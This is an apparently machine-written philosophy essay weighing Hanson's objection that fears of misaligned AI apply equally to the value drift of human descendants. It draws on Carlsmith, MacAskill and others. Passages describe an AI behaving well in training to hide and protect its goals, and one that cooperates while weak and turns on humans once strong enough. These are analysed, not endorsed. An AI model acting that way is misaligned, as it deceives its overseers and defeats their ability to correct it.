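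In a second version, the machine produces children with exactly the same values as their parents. Using it would keep values as constant as possible, but the post argues that parents should refuse this one too, because the children would lose some of their freedom and their ability to change their minds. Parents who refuse for this reason want their children's values to be able to change, but that doesn't commit them to welcoming the pyramid builders, who are no freer than ordinary children and may be less free. The post accuses Hanson of reasoning as if we had to either cling to present values or accept any change.

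This is a good answer to the charge that people who fear AI must fear all change. Carlsmith makes a similar point about tolerance with a man called Bob, who likes to murder. Bob is different from you, and you are right to keep your babies away from him. But Bob is human and so are the pyramid builders, which means that neither example gives us a difference between AIs and human descendants. They show that what worries us is a creature's values, whatever its ancestry. Hanson could agree and say that ordinary cultural change may produce people like the pyramid builders. (Ancient Egypt did put a good deal of labour into pyramids.)

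The story is also a problem for the most general version of the argument about AI. If slightly different values are enough to ruin a future, parents should seriously consider using the second machine, since ordinary children always differ a little from their parents. Anyone who finds it obvious that the parents should refuse already believes that some changes in values are harmless, and so needs a reason to think that AIs are more likely than our descendants to change in the harmful ways.

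### Steering

One possible reason is that people are careful about what they pass on. The comparison with engines in the comments on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* makes this point. Joy could be rare among possible minds, as working engines are rare among arrangements of iron, and still be common among our descendants if people who value joy make sure their children can feel it.

If this is right, it blocks the inference that the future will be worthless because valuable minds are rare. It also limits the premise that training doesn't determine what a mind will want, by making an exception for training by someone who knows what they are doing. It does less to block the lethal conclusion, because a nation could carefully pass on its love of music and good company and still wipe out its neighbours.

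Hanson asked in reply why informed steering should be more feasible for human descendants than for AIs. By one measure it is much less feasible. Developers choose an AI's training data and the formula that scores its outputs, as the LessWrong post points out, and they can start again if they dislike the result. Parents can do none of this with their children. In a passage that a reader quoted under the 2026 repost of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Maarten Boudry offers a test from biology, which counts an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats pass only in part, since most of them roam and choose their own mates, and human beings fail. AI systems pass easily so long as people decide which models to develop and release.

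But someone can control a process without knowing what it will produce. A mechanic who can change every line of an engine's blueprint, but has no idea how engines work, is not steering in the sense relevant to the comparison with parents. Parents have fewer controls than AI developers, but they know roughly what those controls do. When they praise a child for sharing, they rely on the child already caring about praise, and they understand the child's brain fairly well because they have a similar one. So the argument from steering depends heavily on shared biology.

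Both sides can find support in the misbehaviour of early chatbots. The LessWrong post cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which at launch behaved in ways the company almost certainly did not want, as evidence that developers struggle to get the behaviour they intend. Boudry observes that companies hurry to correct such behaviour, as when chatbots encouraged journalists to leave their spouses. Both could be right, since people can fail to predict what a system will do and still fix it afterwards.

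How long they can go on fixing it is disputed. Hanson thinks there may be a long period in which people reward the behaviour they like. In *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, his round-up of reactions to the book, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that our influence will decline rapidly once AI is sufficiently superhuman, and that by then there may be no "we" able to steer anything.

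Parents lose their influence too, however. By the time children are strong enough to ignore their parents, the parents can no longer retrain them, yet most children don't turn murderous. Something other than continued parental control must explain this. Perhaps values can become fixed before control ends, which would be encouraging about AI, or perhaps human children start out with suitable dispositions, which would give no such encouragement.

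Paul Christiano has discussed animal breeding as an alternative to the analogy with evolution. He thinks that if the smartest friendly people bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, the resulting humans would quite likely have these traits throughout the present range of human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that the process would eventually break down, at abilities far beyond those of current humans. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about minds at that level, so someone could accept Christiano's whole account and still share their fear of superintelligence.

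One of Hanson's readers raised a different objection to the engine comparison, pointing out that hearts have changed for about 500 million years with no engineer in charge, and most of today's hearts are better than the first ones. Unguided change need not be random. Animals with bad hearts died, so natural selection kept hearts working. But it will keep our descendants joyful or kind only if those traits help them to survive and reproduce, or help their cultures to spread, which is quite possible. Since nobody would be guiding that process, this defence of our descendants concedes Hanson's point that unguided change can preserve what we care about. The question would then be which traits selection will favour in AIs, and at present that depends largely on what people want from them.

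### Endorsement on reflection

Another commenter on the review suggested that human societies tend to change in ways that people would approve of if they thought carefully, and that they may be getting better at it. AIs differ, in his view, because training breaks this connection between how values change and what people would approve of. An AI that has taken over may revise its values in ways that it endorses, but the values it starts from will have nothing to do with ours.

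If an AI already has goals of its own and realises that it is in training, it has a motive to behave perfectly whatever those goals are, because bad behaviour would lead the training procedure to alter it, perhaps including its goals. The procedure then cannot distinguish an AI with good goals from one with terrible goals, because both get the same score. The commenter concluded that training would select for ability and leave the goals more or less random.

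This difference concerns the premise that values different from ours lead to a worthless future. A change we would accept on reflection is not drift, and even Yudkowsky's fragility thesis allows for it. The difference could also help with the lethal conclusion, since few of us would endorse descendants who wanted to exterminate us, however long we reflected.

Hanson replied that the book discusses only changes due to selection or training, and all our descendants will undergo such changes. He asked whether the commenter thought human changes had some other cause. The commenter answered that human changes have the same kind of cause but are "somewhat correlated" with what we value on reflection. This is a fair reply, because the cause of a change doesn't settle whether we would approve of it. It also makes the difference between AIs and human descendants one of degree, so it can support fearing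 AIs more but not the view that our human descendants are perfectly safe.

Hanson's more fundamental objection is that human values have mostly changed through competition and accident, and that our ancestors would deplore the result. Carlsmith points out that almost anybody is glad of the process that gave them their values, so it would be a mistake to answer Hanson by saying we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't prevent us from having ours. If we carelessly created a future full of creatures who wanted to maximise suffering, they would also be glad that we hadn't interfered.

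The key question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. On the traditional view they would, and Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had somehow prevented the abolition of slavery. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks or earlier hunter-gatherers would be on reflection. He also notes that the question may not be wholly empirical, because people disagree about which ways of changing one's mind count as rational. For example, they might disagree about whether a Greek who came to accept our views after twenty years in a modern city, rather than after hearing arguments, had changed his mind rationally.

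The claim about AI training is more doubtful than the claim about the Greeks. If an AI hides its goals to protect them, that explains why further training would fail to improve them, but not why they would be random in the first place. The AI must have acquired them before it could deceive anyone, when training could still affect them. If it had by then absorbed much of human morality from human writing, it would be protecting that. It might equally have absorbed a distorted version and then protected the distortions. Deception makes early mistakes permanent, but we need other evidence to know how bad those mistakes will be.

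### Overlap in time

For many people, the obvious difference between a superintelligence and the human beings of the year 3000 is that only the superintelligence can kill them. Unlike the previous two differences, this one depends on when our successors live. One commenter told Hanson that many generations will always separate us from descendants whose values are far from ours, whereas we will share the world with misaligned AIs. A reader of Hanson's 2023 post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, complained that Hanson had not listed "all humans die" among the ways the two futures differ.

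The premise that most goals leave no room for us implies a threat to our lives only if we are alive when those goals are pursued. The difference in timing between AIs and distant human descendants is therefore relevant to the conclusion that AIs would kill us, and this follows from the premise itself, without any special addition to the argument. Timing is irrelevant to the conclusion that the future would lack value, because a galaxy without joy is equally joyless whether it comes about in 2050 or in a million years.

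Hanson answers that fast cultural change would let us meet our strange descendants, but this depends on his forecast of a fiftyfold acceleration. If the forecast is wrong, the difference between AIs and human descendants remains for anyone now alive.

His parody about Icelanders doesn't need the forecast, because its killers and victims are both alive in 2300. The timing shows that we won't be the victims, but the parity objection requires only that the prediction of a massacre be incredible. The point about overlap therefore answers the claim that our descendants will kill us, but not the claim that they will kill each other.

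The commenter thought that most people would still care much more about the first claim. He put this in terms of discount rates, which measure how much less a person cares about something the later it happens. He guessed that more than 90 percent of people alive discount the future enough to think their own death worse than the loss of everything they value ten generations from now. This may well explain why AI frightens people more than cultural drift does. But the argument in dispute is about how likely an outcome is, and caring more about an outcome is not a reason to expect it.

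We also have some experience of living alongside more powerful people whose values differ from ours. Every generation grows old among younger adults who run the economy and the army and often find their elders' opinions absurd, but rarely kill them. This counts against the idea that power and different values are enough to cause a massacre, though many conquerors in history have shown the weaker side no mercy. Affection, law and habit seem to protect the elderly, as perhaps does young people's awareness that they will one day be old themselves. If AIs are more dangerous to us than our grandchildren, it will be because AIs lack similar restraints.

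### Speed

Hanson told the commenter that his complaint was really about rates of change, not the kind of change. The commenter agreed, but added that "quantity has a quality all of its own." Others had also told Hanson that AIs might change faster than human descendants. In his review, he replied that cultural change should be pretty fast too, and that he doesn't see why he should care about clock time rather than the rate at which the creatures concerned experience events.

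Two civilisations could each go through a thousand years' worth of experience from where we are now, one in a thousand years and the other, thinking a hundred times faster, in ten. If they end up with the same values, it is hard to see why the faster civilisation's future should be worth any less. Hanson has argued similarly that if we care less about later generations for altruistic reasons, the discount should follow the actual rate of change rather than calendar time. This seems right as a reply about the value conclusion.

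Hanson's appeal to the rate of experienced events is less convincing about the lethal conclusion, because "the creatures concerned" include us, and our own experience would not speed up. MIRI imagines minds that work ten thousand times faster than humans. If a parliament took a year to pass a law about them, they would have the equivalent of ten thousand years to prepare for it. Children live at the same speed as their parents, so parents can notice a problem and respond before the child has moved on. The ratio between the speed of AI minds and ours matters here, and it is the same however we measure time. Hanson's own standard therefore gives us a reason to worry about minds much faster than our own.

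Speed also matters because slow change gives everyone more chances to reverse one generation's mistakes. Some people say they are happy to entrust the future to the next generation only because it can't do anything irreversible, such as fixing its values for ever or wrecking the biosphere. But that condition applies to human beings too, and people with sufficiently advanced technology would not meet it.

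Hanson finds it implausible that an AI will suddenly explode in ability. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* replies that the fear does not depend on this assumption, and compares the danger to a phase transition in physics. Water that warms gradually still begins to boil at a particular temperature. Similarly, an AI with goals opposed to ours does best to cooperate while it is weak and to turn on us once it is strong enough to win. A small improvement could carry it across that threshold after years of good behaviour.

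This removes the need for a sudden breakthrough, but it also makes speed a less important difference between AIs and humans. A human faction that wanted the rest of us gone would have the same reason to wait until it was strong. Emulated human brains, which Hanson counts among our descendants, could also run much faster than ours. So speed can make an enemy more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AIs are more likely than people to become enemies.

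### Shared biology and upbringing

The differences in steering and in endorsement both seem to depend on the kind of mind doing the learning. Yudkowsky and others who share his fears worry that machine learning may not reproduce the particular set of drives that evolution gave human beings. As Carlsmith notes, they are not bothered that AIs are made of silicon. Hanson's doubt that the contrast between "metal and math" and parenting matters much would be justified if that contrast were only about materials.

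This difference bears on the premise that training doesn't fix what a mind will want, because training combined with an inherited human brain might narrow the possibilities a great deal, even if training alone would not. It could also weaken the premise that most goals leave no room for us, if human beings are born with some capacity for sympathy. And it gives a reason to resist the value conclusion about descendants, since descendants with brains like ours will presumably still be able to enjoy things, whatever their culture teaches them. Only this one of the five differences applies independently to both conclusions.

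Hanson replies that culture makes humans quite pliable, and he sees no obvious limit to the values it can produce. He expects genetic engineering and direct changes to emulated brains to make our descendants even more pliable. He grants that AIs could in principle have any values, but he thinks that in practice the AIs of the near future will have values suited to the roles they take over from people.

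One defender of the difference between AIs and human descendants responded that biology biases humans very strongly towards certain values, even if it sets no hard limits, and that AIs need not have these biases. Hanson's examples of cultural change don't really count against this, because worship, family loyalty and romantic love are all recognisably human concerns. Cultures may select and rank such concerns very differently without producing anyone who cares only about paperclips. To show there are no limits, Hanson would need an example of a whole people who lacked something as basic as affection for their own children.

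But biases of this kind haven't stopped people from killing each other. Every conqueror who slaughtered a city had a human brain, just as Bob does. Sharing a species gives some reassurance, but not much, that a powerful group will spare a weaker one. The difference between AIs and human descendants is better evidence that our descendants will have lives worth living than that they will be gentle.

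Upbringing might compensate for an AI's unfamiliar brain. One of Hanson's readers proposed that we raise AIs among people, encourage honesty and punish deceit, so that they come to care about us. Another objected that psychopaths also grow up among people and learn from this how to exploit them. The first reader answered that childhood experience strongly influences who becomes a psychopath, and that animals that people treat well are usually less aggressive. The reply was that we tend to think of the few species that tolerate such treatment. A dog raised in a loving home is usually safe with a child, but an adult wolf may not be, even if its owners treated it kindly as a pup.

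These examples suggest that the effect of an upbringing depends on the kind of mind being brought up. This supports the people who fear AI, but it's unclear how much, because we can't infer how a language model responds to human culture from how wolves do. Unlike wolves, language models learn from human writing. A model that has learned to predict billions of pages of it has taken in far more of our culture than any animal, and in some respects more than any child, although it hasn't had anything much like a childhood.

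How much biology matters also depends on where human values come from. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge rejects the idea that they are arbitrary and ineffable facts about us. If there are general reasons why social creatures value what they do, other kinds of mind might share some of our values without sharing our ancestry. But a reader of the LessWrong post started from a similar idea and drew the opposite conclusion. If values arise from circumstances, he asked, what use would an AI have for romantic love when it can reproduce by copying itself? It could even fill its society with clones, which would have little need for the habits that let strangers cooperate. To decide between these views, we would have to know which features of our circumstances produced which values, and whether AIs' circumstances will have the same features.

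Even if biology now separates human descendants from AIs in a way that matters, it may not always do so. The more our descendants redesign their own brains, the less inherited human drives will keep their values familiar. The difference is real and fairly large for the next few generations, but it may have disappeared for people a million years from now. Anyone who relies on it to deny the companionship claim therefore has to say which descendants they mean.

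### Cowie's dilemma applied to AI

If parity objections could never work, there would be no need to look for differences between AIs and human descendants. Cowie thinks that companions arguments in metaethics can't work. Our grounds for accepting the companion either extend to morality, which makes the comparison redundant, or they don't, in which case the parity fails. He states this dilemma in a form that applies to any subject. Here, whatever convinces us that our changed descendants will be neither lethal nor worthless either has a counterpart that applies to AIs or has none.

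Suppose our descendants will be safe because they will have human brains. AIs won't have them, so this is a relevant difference and the parity objection fails. Now suppose our descendants will be safe because they will inherit human culture. AIs have a counterpart to this, since they learn from human writing. But if inheriting our culture is enough to make a mind safe, we can argue directly that AIs will be safe, as Hanson in effect does when he says that they will inherit laughter, love and liberty from us. On Cowie's reasoning, the comparison with descendants then adds nothing to the argument.

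As in metaethics, the dilemma fails when the premise allows no exceptions. If someone claims that every powerful mind whose values come from selection or training will kill the weak, then harmless descendants are a counterexample, whatever made them harmless. A defender who replied that the descendants have human brains would be adding an exception to the premise, and so defending a different argument.

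However, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write about what is likely, and the dilemma has more force there. Someone who says that most trained minds would turn out badly can accept that ours are an exception and still be just as worried about AIs. Cosker-Rowland's reply to Cowie suggests that this is reasonable only if AIs are a different kind of case, as faith healers were in her story about the father whose daughter knew all about an island.

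A referee objected that the father might become slightly more confident in his daughter and still think her next answer will probably be wrong. Cosker-Rowland answers that the father's original doubt was his great confidence that if nothing explains a connection between his daughter and the island, she will get such questions wrong. He has now seen her get them right even though nothing explains the connection, so he can't keep that confidence. Much of the fear of AI rests on a similar conditional, that if nobody controls how a mind's values form, the values will be terrible. A person who trusts the uncontrolled drift of human culture has to give up this conditional, at least in its general form.

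One weakness in the parallel is that the father has heard his daughter's answers, while nobody has met our distant descendants, so our confidence in them is itself a forecast. We know how earlier cultural change turned out, but we judge the outcome by the values it gave us. It is also unclear whether AIs are more like the daughter's next answer or more like the faith healer. They belong with our descendants if what matters is that a mind learns from human culture, but not if it must do so with a human brain.

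The dilemma also assumes that we know what X is. The people who answered Hanson on Twitter could hardly explain why they trusted human descendants more, so they couldn't say whether their reasons also applied to AIs. The comparison is then worth making even if it turns out to be redundant, because it prompts people to look for their reasons. They may discover that they were relying on something AIs share, or that they never had good grounds for trusting their descendants.

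X may also have several parts, only some of which extend to AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that our descendants' values will stay tolerable if either of two safeguards works. Their biology works with probability *b*, the culture they inherit works with probability *c*, and the two are independent. The chance that their values stay tolerable is then

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

An AI has only the second safeguard, culture. If culture works as well on machines as on people, the AI's chance is *c*, and if it works less well, the chance is lower. Suppose it works equally well. If *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, our descendants' chance is 0.9 and the AI's is 0.5. If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, our descendants' chance is still 0.9, but the AI's is 0.8. So two people can be equally confident about human descendants and disagree sharply about AIs.

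Neither half of Cowie's dilemma describes these people well. Their grounds for trusting descendants partly extend to AIs, which is enough to make total despair about AI unreasonable but not enough to make AIs as safe as people. The comparison is useful because it makes them ask how much of their confidence comes from biology and how much from culture. It also implies that if our descendants redesign their brains so thoroughly that the first safeguard disappears, their chance falls to *c* as well, and anyone who still trusts them more than AIs will need another reason.

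## The reply that accepts the conclusion about human descendants

Anyone who can't find such a reason could stop trusting their descendants. They can keep the premise that a future shaped by different values is nearly worthless, and accept that this applies to a great many human futures as well as the AI ones. Hanson's costliness claim, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, is the assumption that hardly anybody will want to say this. Someone who accepts the conclusion answers that it may well be true, and that its grimness doesn't show the argument is bad.

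Few people would accept the lethal conclusion, so this reply is mostly about the value conclusion and people in the distant future. Like the philosophers who deny that there are reasons for belief, people who accept the value conclusion need not contradict themselves, but they may have to believe other things that are harder to accept.

### More influence over the future

Carlsmith asks what would follow if Hanson were right about the facts. Suppose that human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants were no better from our point of view than paperclippers. (A paperclipper is an AI that wants only to turn everything into paperclips, the stock example of a mind with worthless goals.) Carlsmith concludes that if we care whether the future is good, we have reason to seek more influence over what future people will value. The drift would be a second problem to address alongside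 AI risk, not a reason to stop worrying about AI.

He limits this to one part of the alignment problem, making sure that the future is good. The other part, keeping everyone alive, doesn't arise again with our distant descendants. The conclusion also assumes that somebody can influence what those descendants value. If nothing we do will affect what people value in ten thousand years, it would be sad to learn that their values will be worthless, but we could do nothing about it.

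We would want to leave room for changes that we would endorse on reflection, so more influence need not mean fixing today's opinions for ever. It need not mean brainwashing anyone either. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. If you divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, a man who believes in moral duties, you haven't tampered with Sally's mind, because Sally doesn't exist. He admits that this defence fits AI less well, because developers don't create an AI's mind from scratch. The same difficulty arises for much of our influence on human beings, since parents and schools also work on minds that already exist. The example best fits people who won't be born for centuries, and they are the people we have the least control over.

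Carlsmith is still uneasy about diverting the boulder. People who were sure they knew what humanity should become have done terrible things, and he thinks Hanson is right to see a connection between controlling future people and controlling AIs. But if the alternative is a worthless future, these worries are a reason to use our influence carefully rather than give it up.

### Whether the Greeks would regret us

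Almost any creature is glad to have its own values, so it proves little that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays that includes two written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) illustrates a similar point with an image from Douglas Hofstadter. As the sun sets over the sea, everyone on the beach sees a line of glints on the water that points straight at them, and each could think they were lucky to be standing in the right place. History similarly seems to have been heading towards our values, but it would have seemed to be heading towards whatever values people ended up with.

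Carlsmith's test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would regret what we value. Either answer is awkward for Hanson. If they wouldn't regret it, they did well to leave us alone. But then the change from their values to ours wasn't drift, so it can't reassure us about descendants whose values do drift.

If the Greeks would be horrified even after reflection, as Hanson believes, they lost something that mattered to them, and a Greek who foresaw it would have had a reason to intervene. Carlsmith observes that if we follow their example, we should expect to be horrified too, and he asks why that would be good. Some philosophers think that ideal reflection would show us the moral truth. On their view, a future that would horrify us after such reflection really is horrifying.

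Hanson could fall back on fairness and argue that no generation is entitled to decide what the next one will value. This principle is respectable, but it concerns what we may do about the future, not how good the future will be. Someone could follow it and still accept that our descendants will make a worthless world.

The test also allows for partial regret. One reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer. The visitor would not understand most of it and would probably think much of value had been lost, but he would recognise families, love and beauty, and could care about a future that contained them. A future full of spotless, empty houses would give him nothing to care about. If this is right, thousands of years of change have caused far less than the nearly total loss that the general premise predicts. Anyone who accepts the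 conclusion about our descendants has to think either that the visitor would be much more appalled or that future changes will be much larger than past ones.

### How far the distrust spreads

The premise that condemns our descendants may apply to others too, and Carlsmith takes it to its limit in *An even deeper atheism*. By atheism he means a lack of trust, first in nature and in intelligence as such, and later in other people. He starts from two of Yudkowsky's assumptions. One is that some very powerful agent will eventually rearrange the universe to suit its goals. The other is that even a goal close to the right one has worthless results when pursued to that extreme. Yudkowsky once wrote that if you had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

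The assumptions give us reason to distrust AIs, whose goals will at best be close to ours. Hanson objects that they also give us reason to distrust our descendants, whose values will also differ from ours by more than a few bytes.

The argument also applies to living people, and not only to tyrants like Stalin. Yudkowsky thinks that a future of one perfect experience repeated forever would be empty, and so would a future spent inside machines that simulate a good life. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with either. If they would still think so on reflection, they are paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, often read the same blogs and reason in the same way as negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative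 utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city. You can take any of the trains if you're only going a few stops, but at the ends of the lines you could be on opposite sides of the map.

Human beings have far more in common with each other than with AIs, but Carlsmith asks how much similarity is enough. Soares expects early AIs to be a tangle of badly connected parts whose final goals will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts, which is also a fair description of people. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects our false beliefs by making our predictions fail, but doesn't correct our values in the same way, and this applies to people as much as to machines.

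You might read a book, fall in love or get ill and end up with slightly different values, without anyone having given you a good reason to change them. If slight differences in values are enough to ruin a future, then you can't trust even your later self with it, and only your present self could safely rule the universe.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He claims that the assumptions have a certain "momentum" in this direction. People who fear AI sometimes lose patience with such questions, because it seems absurd to argue about whose values should prevail while something is about to kill us all. That is a fair answer if AI really is about to kill us. It doesn't help someone who has accepted that our descendants' future will be worthless and must explain why their neighbour's future would be any better.

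### Where the distrust could stop

Reflection is one possible stopping place, since all living people might come to agree if they thought for long enough, even though their descendants, after much more drift, would not. Carlsmith calls such convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt it. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles they may end up very far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, so our present agreement may only show that we haven't reflected enough for our views to diverge.

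Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the essays in the series, compares three possibilities: nobody converges, humans converge with each other but not with AIs, or humans, aliens and AIs broadly converge. The second is a common view, and a convenient one for people who trust humans but not AIs. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible than the others if a very good future is a narrow target, because what humans share by nature is too vague to lead them all to exactly the same moral views. Anything that could, such as much better arguments for the true morality, might well lead other minds to those views too.

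If nobody converges, it may seem that each of us ought to seize as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with rough figures. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power and spend your life successfully increasing it a hundredfold. You might then raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if you ruled everything. They think that if minds do broadly converge, a person who worked to prevent extinction or improve the future could achieve more than that, so it is better to act as if minds converge. They concede that the calculation doesn't work for somebody who is already extremely powerful. It also doesn't give us a reason to trust our neighbours, only a reason not to compete with them for power.

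Carlsmith puts more weight on the balance of power. We don't know what our neighbours would do as rulers of the universe, and we have courts, elections and rival armies partly to stop anyone from gaining that much power. On this view, the main danger is letting any one agent control everything, whatever its values. He doesn't think a balance is enough, because a world divided among several kinds of paperclipper would not be much better than a world with one. Agents with good values also need enough power to protect those values, though they don't need all of it.

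Trade might let even a group with a small share get much of what it wants. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, most people want a pleasant, free society and a minority want the greatest possible total of wellbeing. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well if both groups want as much as they can get of everything. Threats could also undo the gains, since a group might extort concessions by threatening to create things that others find abhorrent.

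A reader of *An even deeper atheism* raised another parity objection, this one about the balance of power. If adding powerful beings with different values to the world makes things worse for us, and all people have different values, then ordinary population growth makes things worse for each of us, because everyone's share of power shrinks. But the reader doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, and concluded that something was wrong with the argument. The argument's conclusion is much harder to accept about population growth than about our remote descendants, since we already live among billions of strangers and can see that it isn't a disaster. However, the example doesn't refute someone who fears a single all-powerful ruler, because no newborn is likely to become one.

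A person who trusts the neighbours because power is balanced has changed the premise. The premise is now that the future will be nearly worthless if one agent with different values controls all of it. Our descendants' future need not be worthless under that premise if they also keep power divided, so this person no longer needs to accept the conclusion about descendants.

Someone can accept the conclusion about distant descendants without extending it to living people by holding that a future loses worth gradually as its values move away from ours. Our neighbours' values differ slightly from ours, and those of people a million years from now may differ greatly. This limit is principled, but it gives up the claim that slight differences are ruinous. Whether our descendants' future will be worthless then depends on how far their values move, which we can't infer from the general premise.

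### Whether the conclusion is so hard to accept

Some writers think we should be less shocked that our descendants may make a future we wouldn't choose. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) points out that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery, epidemics and stricter social hierarchies should follow. As long as competition is strong or there is a good deal of random drift, no generation really chooses the future. It is therefore unclear what people mean when they fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future.

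Garfinkel suggests three clearer fears. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or we might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose a future. All three could happen even if every AI did what its users intended. He compares the third to the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed because of politics, not because of how engineers had designed the bombs.

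This makes the conclusion about descendants more familiar, but not necessarily easier to bear. People who have never controlled how their society changes can still be made worse off by the next change. Garfinkel distinguishes between whether we will have less freedom to choose the outcome and whether the outcome will be worse, and he thinks AI could lead to a change much worse by our standards than farming was by those of hunter-gatherers. He also doubts that human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, so he doesn't fully accept the conclusion.

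His history does suggest how much it would take to act on Carlsmith's advice. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He names three things that could in principle prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. It is hard to see how we could avoid such a future without at least one of them. Teaching children good values would not be enough if competition later put the people who held them at a disadvantage. But a world government strong enough to control competition might also be strong enough to impose one set of values on everyone, which is what the balance of power is supposed to prevent.

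*Better Futures* gives a more direct reason for gloom about human futures. MacAskill measures them on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future we could realistically reach is 1. He puts our chance of surviving this century above 80 percent, but expects a future in which we survive to be worth less than 0.1. Using 80 percent and 0.1, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while raising every future in which we survive to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. He once put the expected value of a future in which we survive below 0.01, and later raised this to between 0.05 and 0.1.

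The estimate is so low partly because one flaw may be enough to spoil an otherwise excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like and at peace with each other and with nature. This society might still treat vast numbers of conscious digital beings as property, or be a tiny fraction of the size it could have been. They suggest that value may behave like a product of several factors. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5 but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The many possible flaws they list include drift and the opposite mistake of keeping early twenty-first-century values and missing the progress that more reflection would bring.

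These essays make it respectable to think that humans, left to themselves, will probably lose most of the value they could have had. But that is much milder than what the general premise implies about our descendants. A future worth 0.05 on this scale could still be wonderful compared with the present world, and its people might be full of joy. Hanson's objection is that the argument implies joyless descendants, and accepting *Better Futures* doesn't require believing that our descendants will be joyless.

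Even the milder view has counterintuitive implications. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, if a future is worth 0.05, then a gamble with a 6 percent chance of the best future and a 94 percent chance of extinction is better than that future for certain. They admit that such comparisons are not intuitively obvious, and add that one can think a gamble better without thinking it right to take it. Still, many people would doubt the scale before they hoped for such a gamble.

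### Hanson's own fears for our culture

Hanson is also pessimistic about our descendants, which may seem to undermine his costliness claim. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world's cultures now change faster from within, differ less from each other and face weaker selection than they did a few centuries ago. He thinks they are probably drifting away from what helps a culture survive and spread. Falling fertility seems to be one result. He expects it to shrink the world's population and then halt innovation, after about as much further progress as earlier rates would have produced in a little over half a century.

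*Don't Enslave Digital Minds* predicts that if nothing changes, small and fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) will overtake the dominant culture within a few centuries. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Hanson, Faggella presents a similar warning that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present order.

This doesn't mean that Hanson accepts the conclusion about descendants, because his warnings are about survival. A culture can die out while its members are enjoying themselves or spread while they are miserable. He expects digital minds to face much stronger selection because they would be so easy to copy. Their wages could fall to subsistence level, and poverty, disease and war could destroy them as easily as they destroyed people several centuries ago. He still counts such minds as a probable cure for cultural drift,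 so he isn't using "adaptive" to mean "good". He also rejects the idea that a future of digital descendants would have no value.

Hanson's warnings weaken his complaint that people who fear AI want too much control over their successors. If the Amish inherit the Earth, people with different values will have replaced us, and Hanson would welcome reforms that might prevent this. So he doesn't think we should be content with whatever descendants we get. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that competition among AIs will produce healthier cultures, and fears that laws to keep AIs aligned with human culture would prevent this. A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without us. Hanson needs to explain whose survival he has in mind, because a civilisation could thrive after getting rid of the people who built it.

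### What remains of the danger from AI

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that an AI future would be worth 0.01 on MacAskill's scale and a human one 0.50. The loss from an AI takeover would then be 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. Now suppose that someone accepts the conclusion about descendants and lowers the value of the human future to 0.02. The loss is now only 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. The main drawback of this reply is that it defends the claim that an AI future would be nearly worthless by conceding that the human one would be too, which removes most of the reason to prefer the human one. MacAskill likewise notes that to call an AI takeover bad in the long term, one has to judge that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours, not just that it would be bad.

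Carlsmith's advice could restore some of the difference. Suppose that people who stay in charge have a one in four chance of noticing the drift and steering towards the future worth 0.50. The human future is then worth 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.14, which is 0.13 more than the AI future, and most of that gap comes from the chance to steer. But if we had the same chance of steering AIs to an equally good future, theirs would be worth about 0.1325, and the difference would almost disappear again. So anyone who accepts the conclusion about descendants and still wants to single out AI needs a relevant difference after all, such as human values being easier to steer.

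None of this changes how bad it would be to kill the people alive now. If an AI would kill all eight billion of us and cultural drift would kill none, that difference remains whether the human future is worth 0.50 or 0.02. Those deaths might not show up in the second decimal place on a scale that measures the fate of whole galaxies, but only because the scale covers so much. A woman who comes to believe that her remote descendants will care about nothing she values has as much reason as before to want her children to grow up.

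## The reply that narrows the original argument

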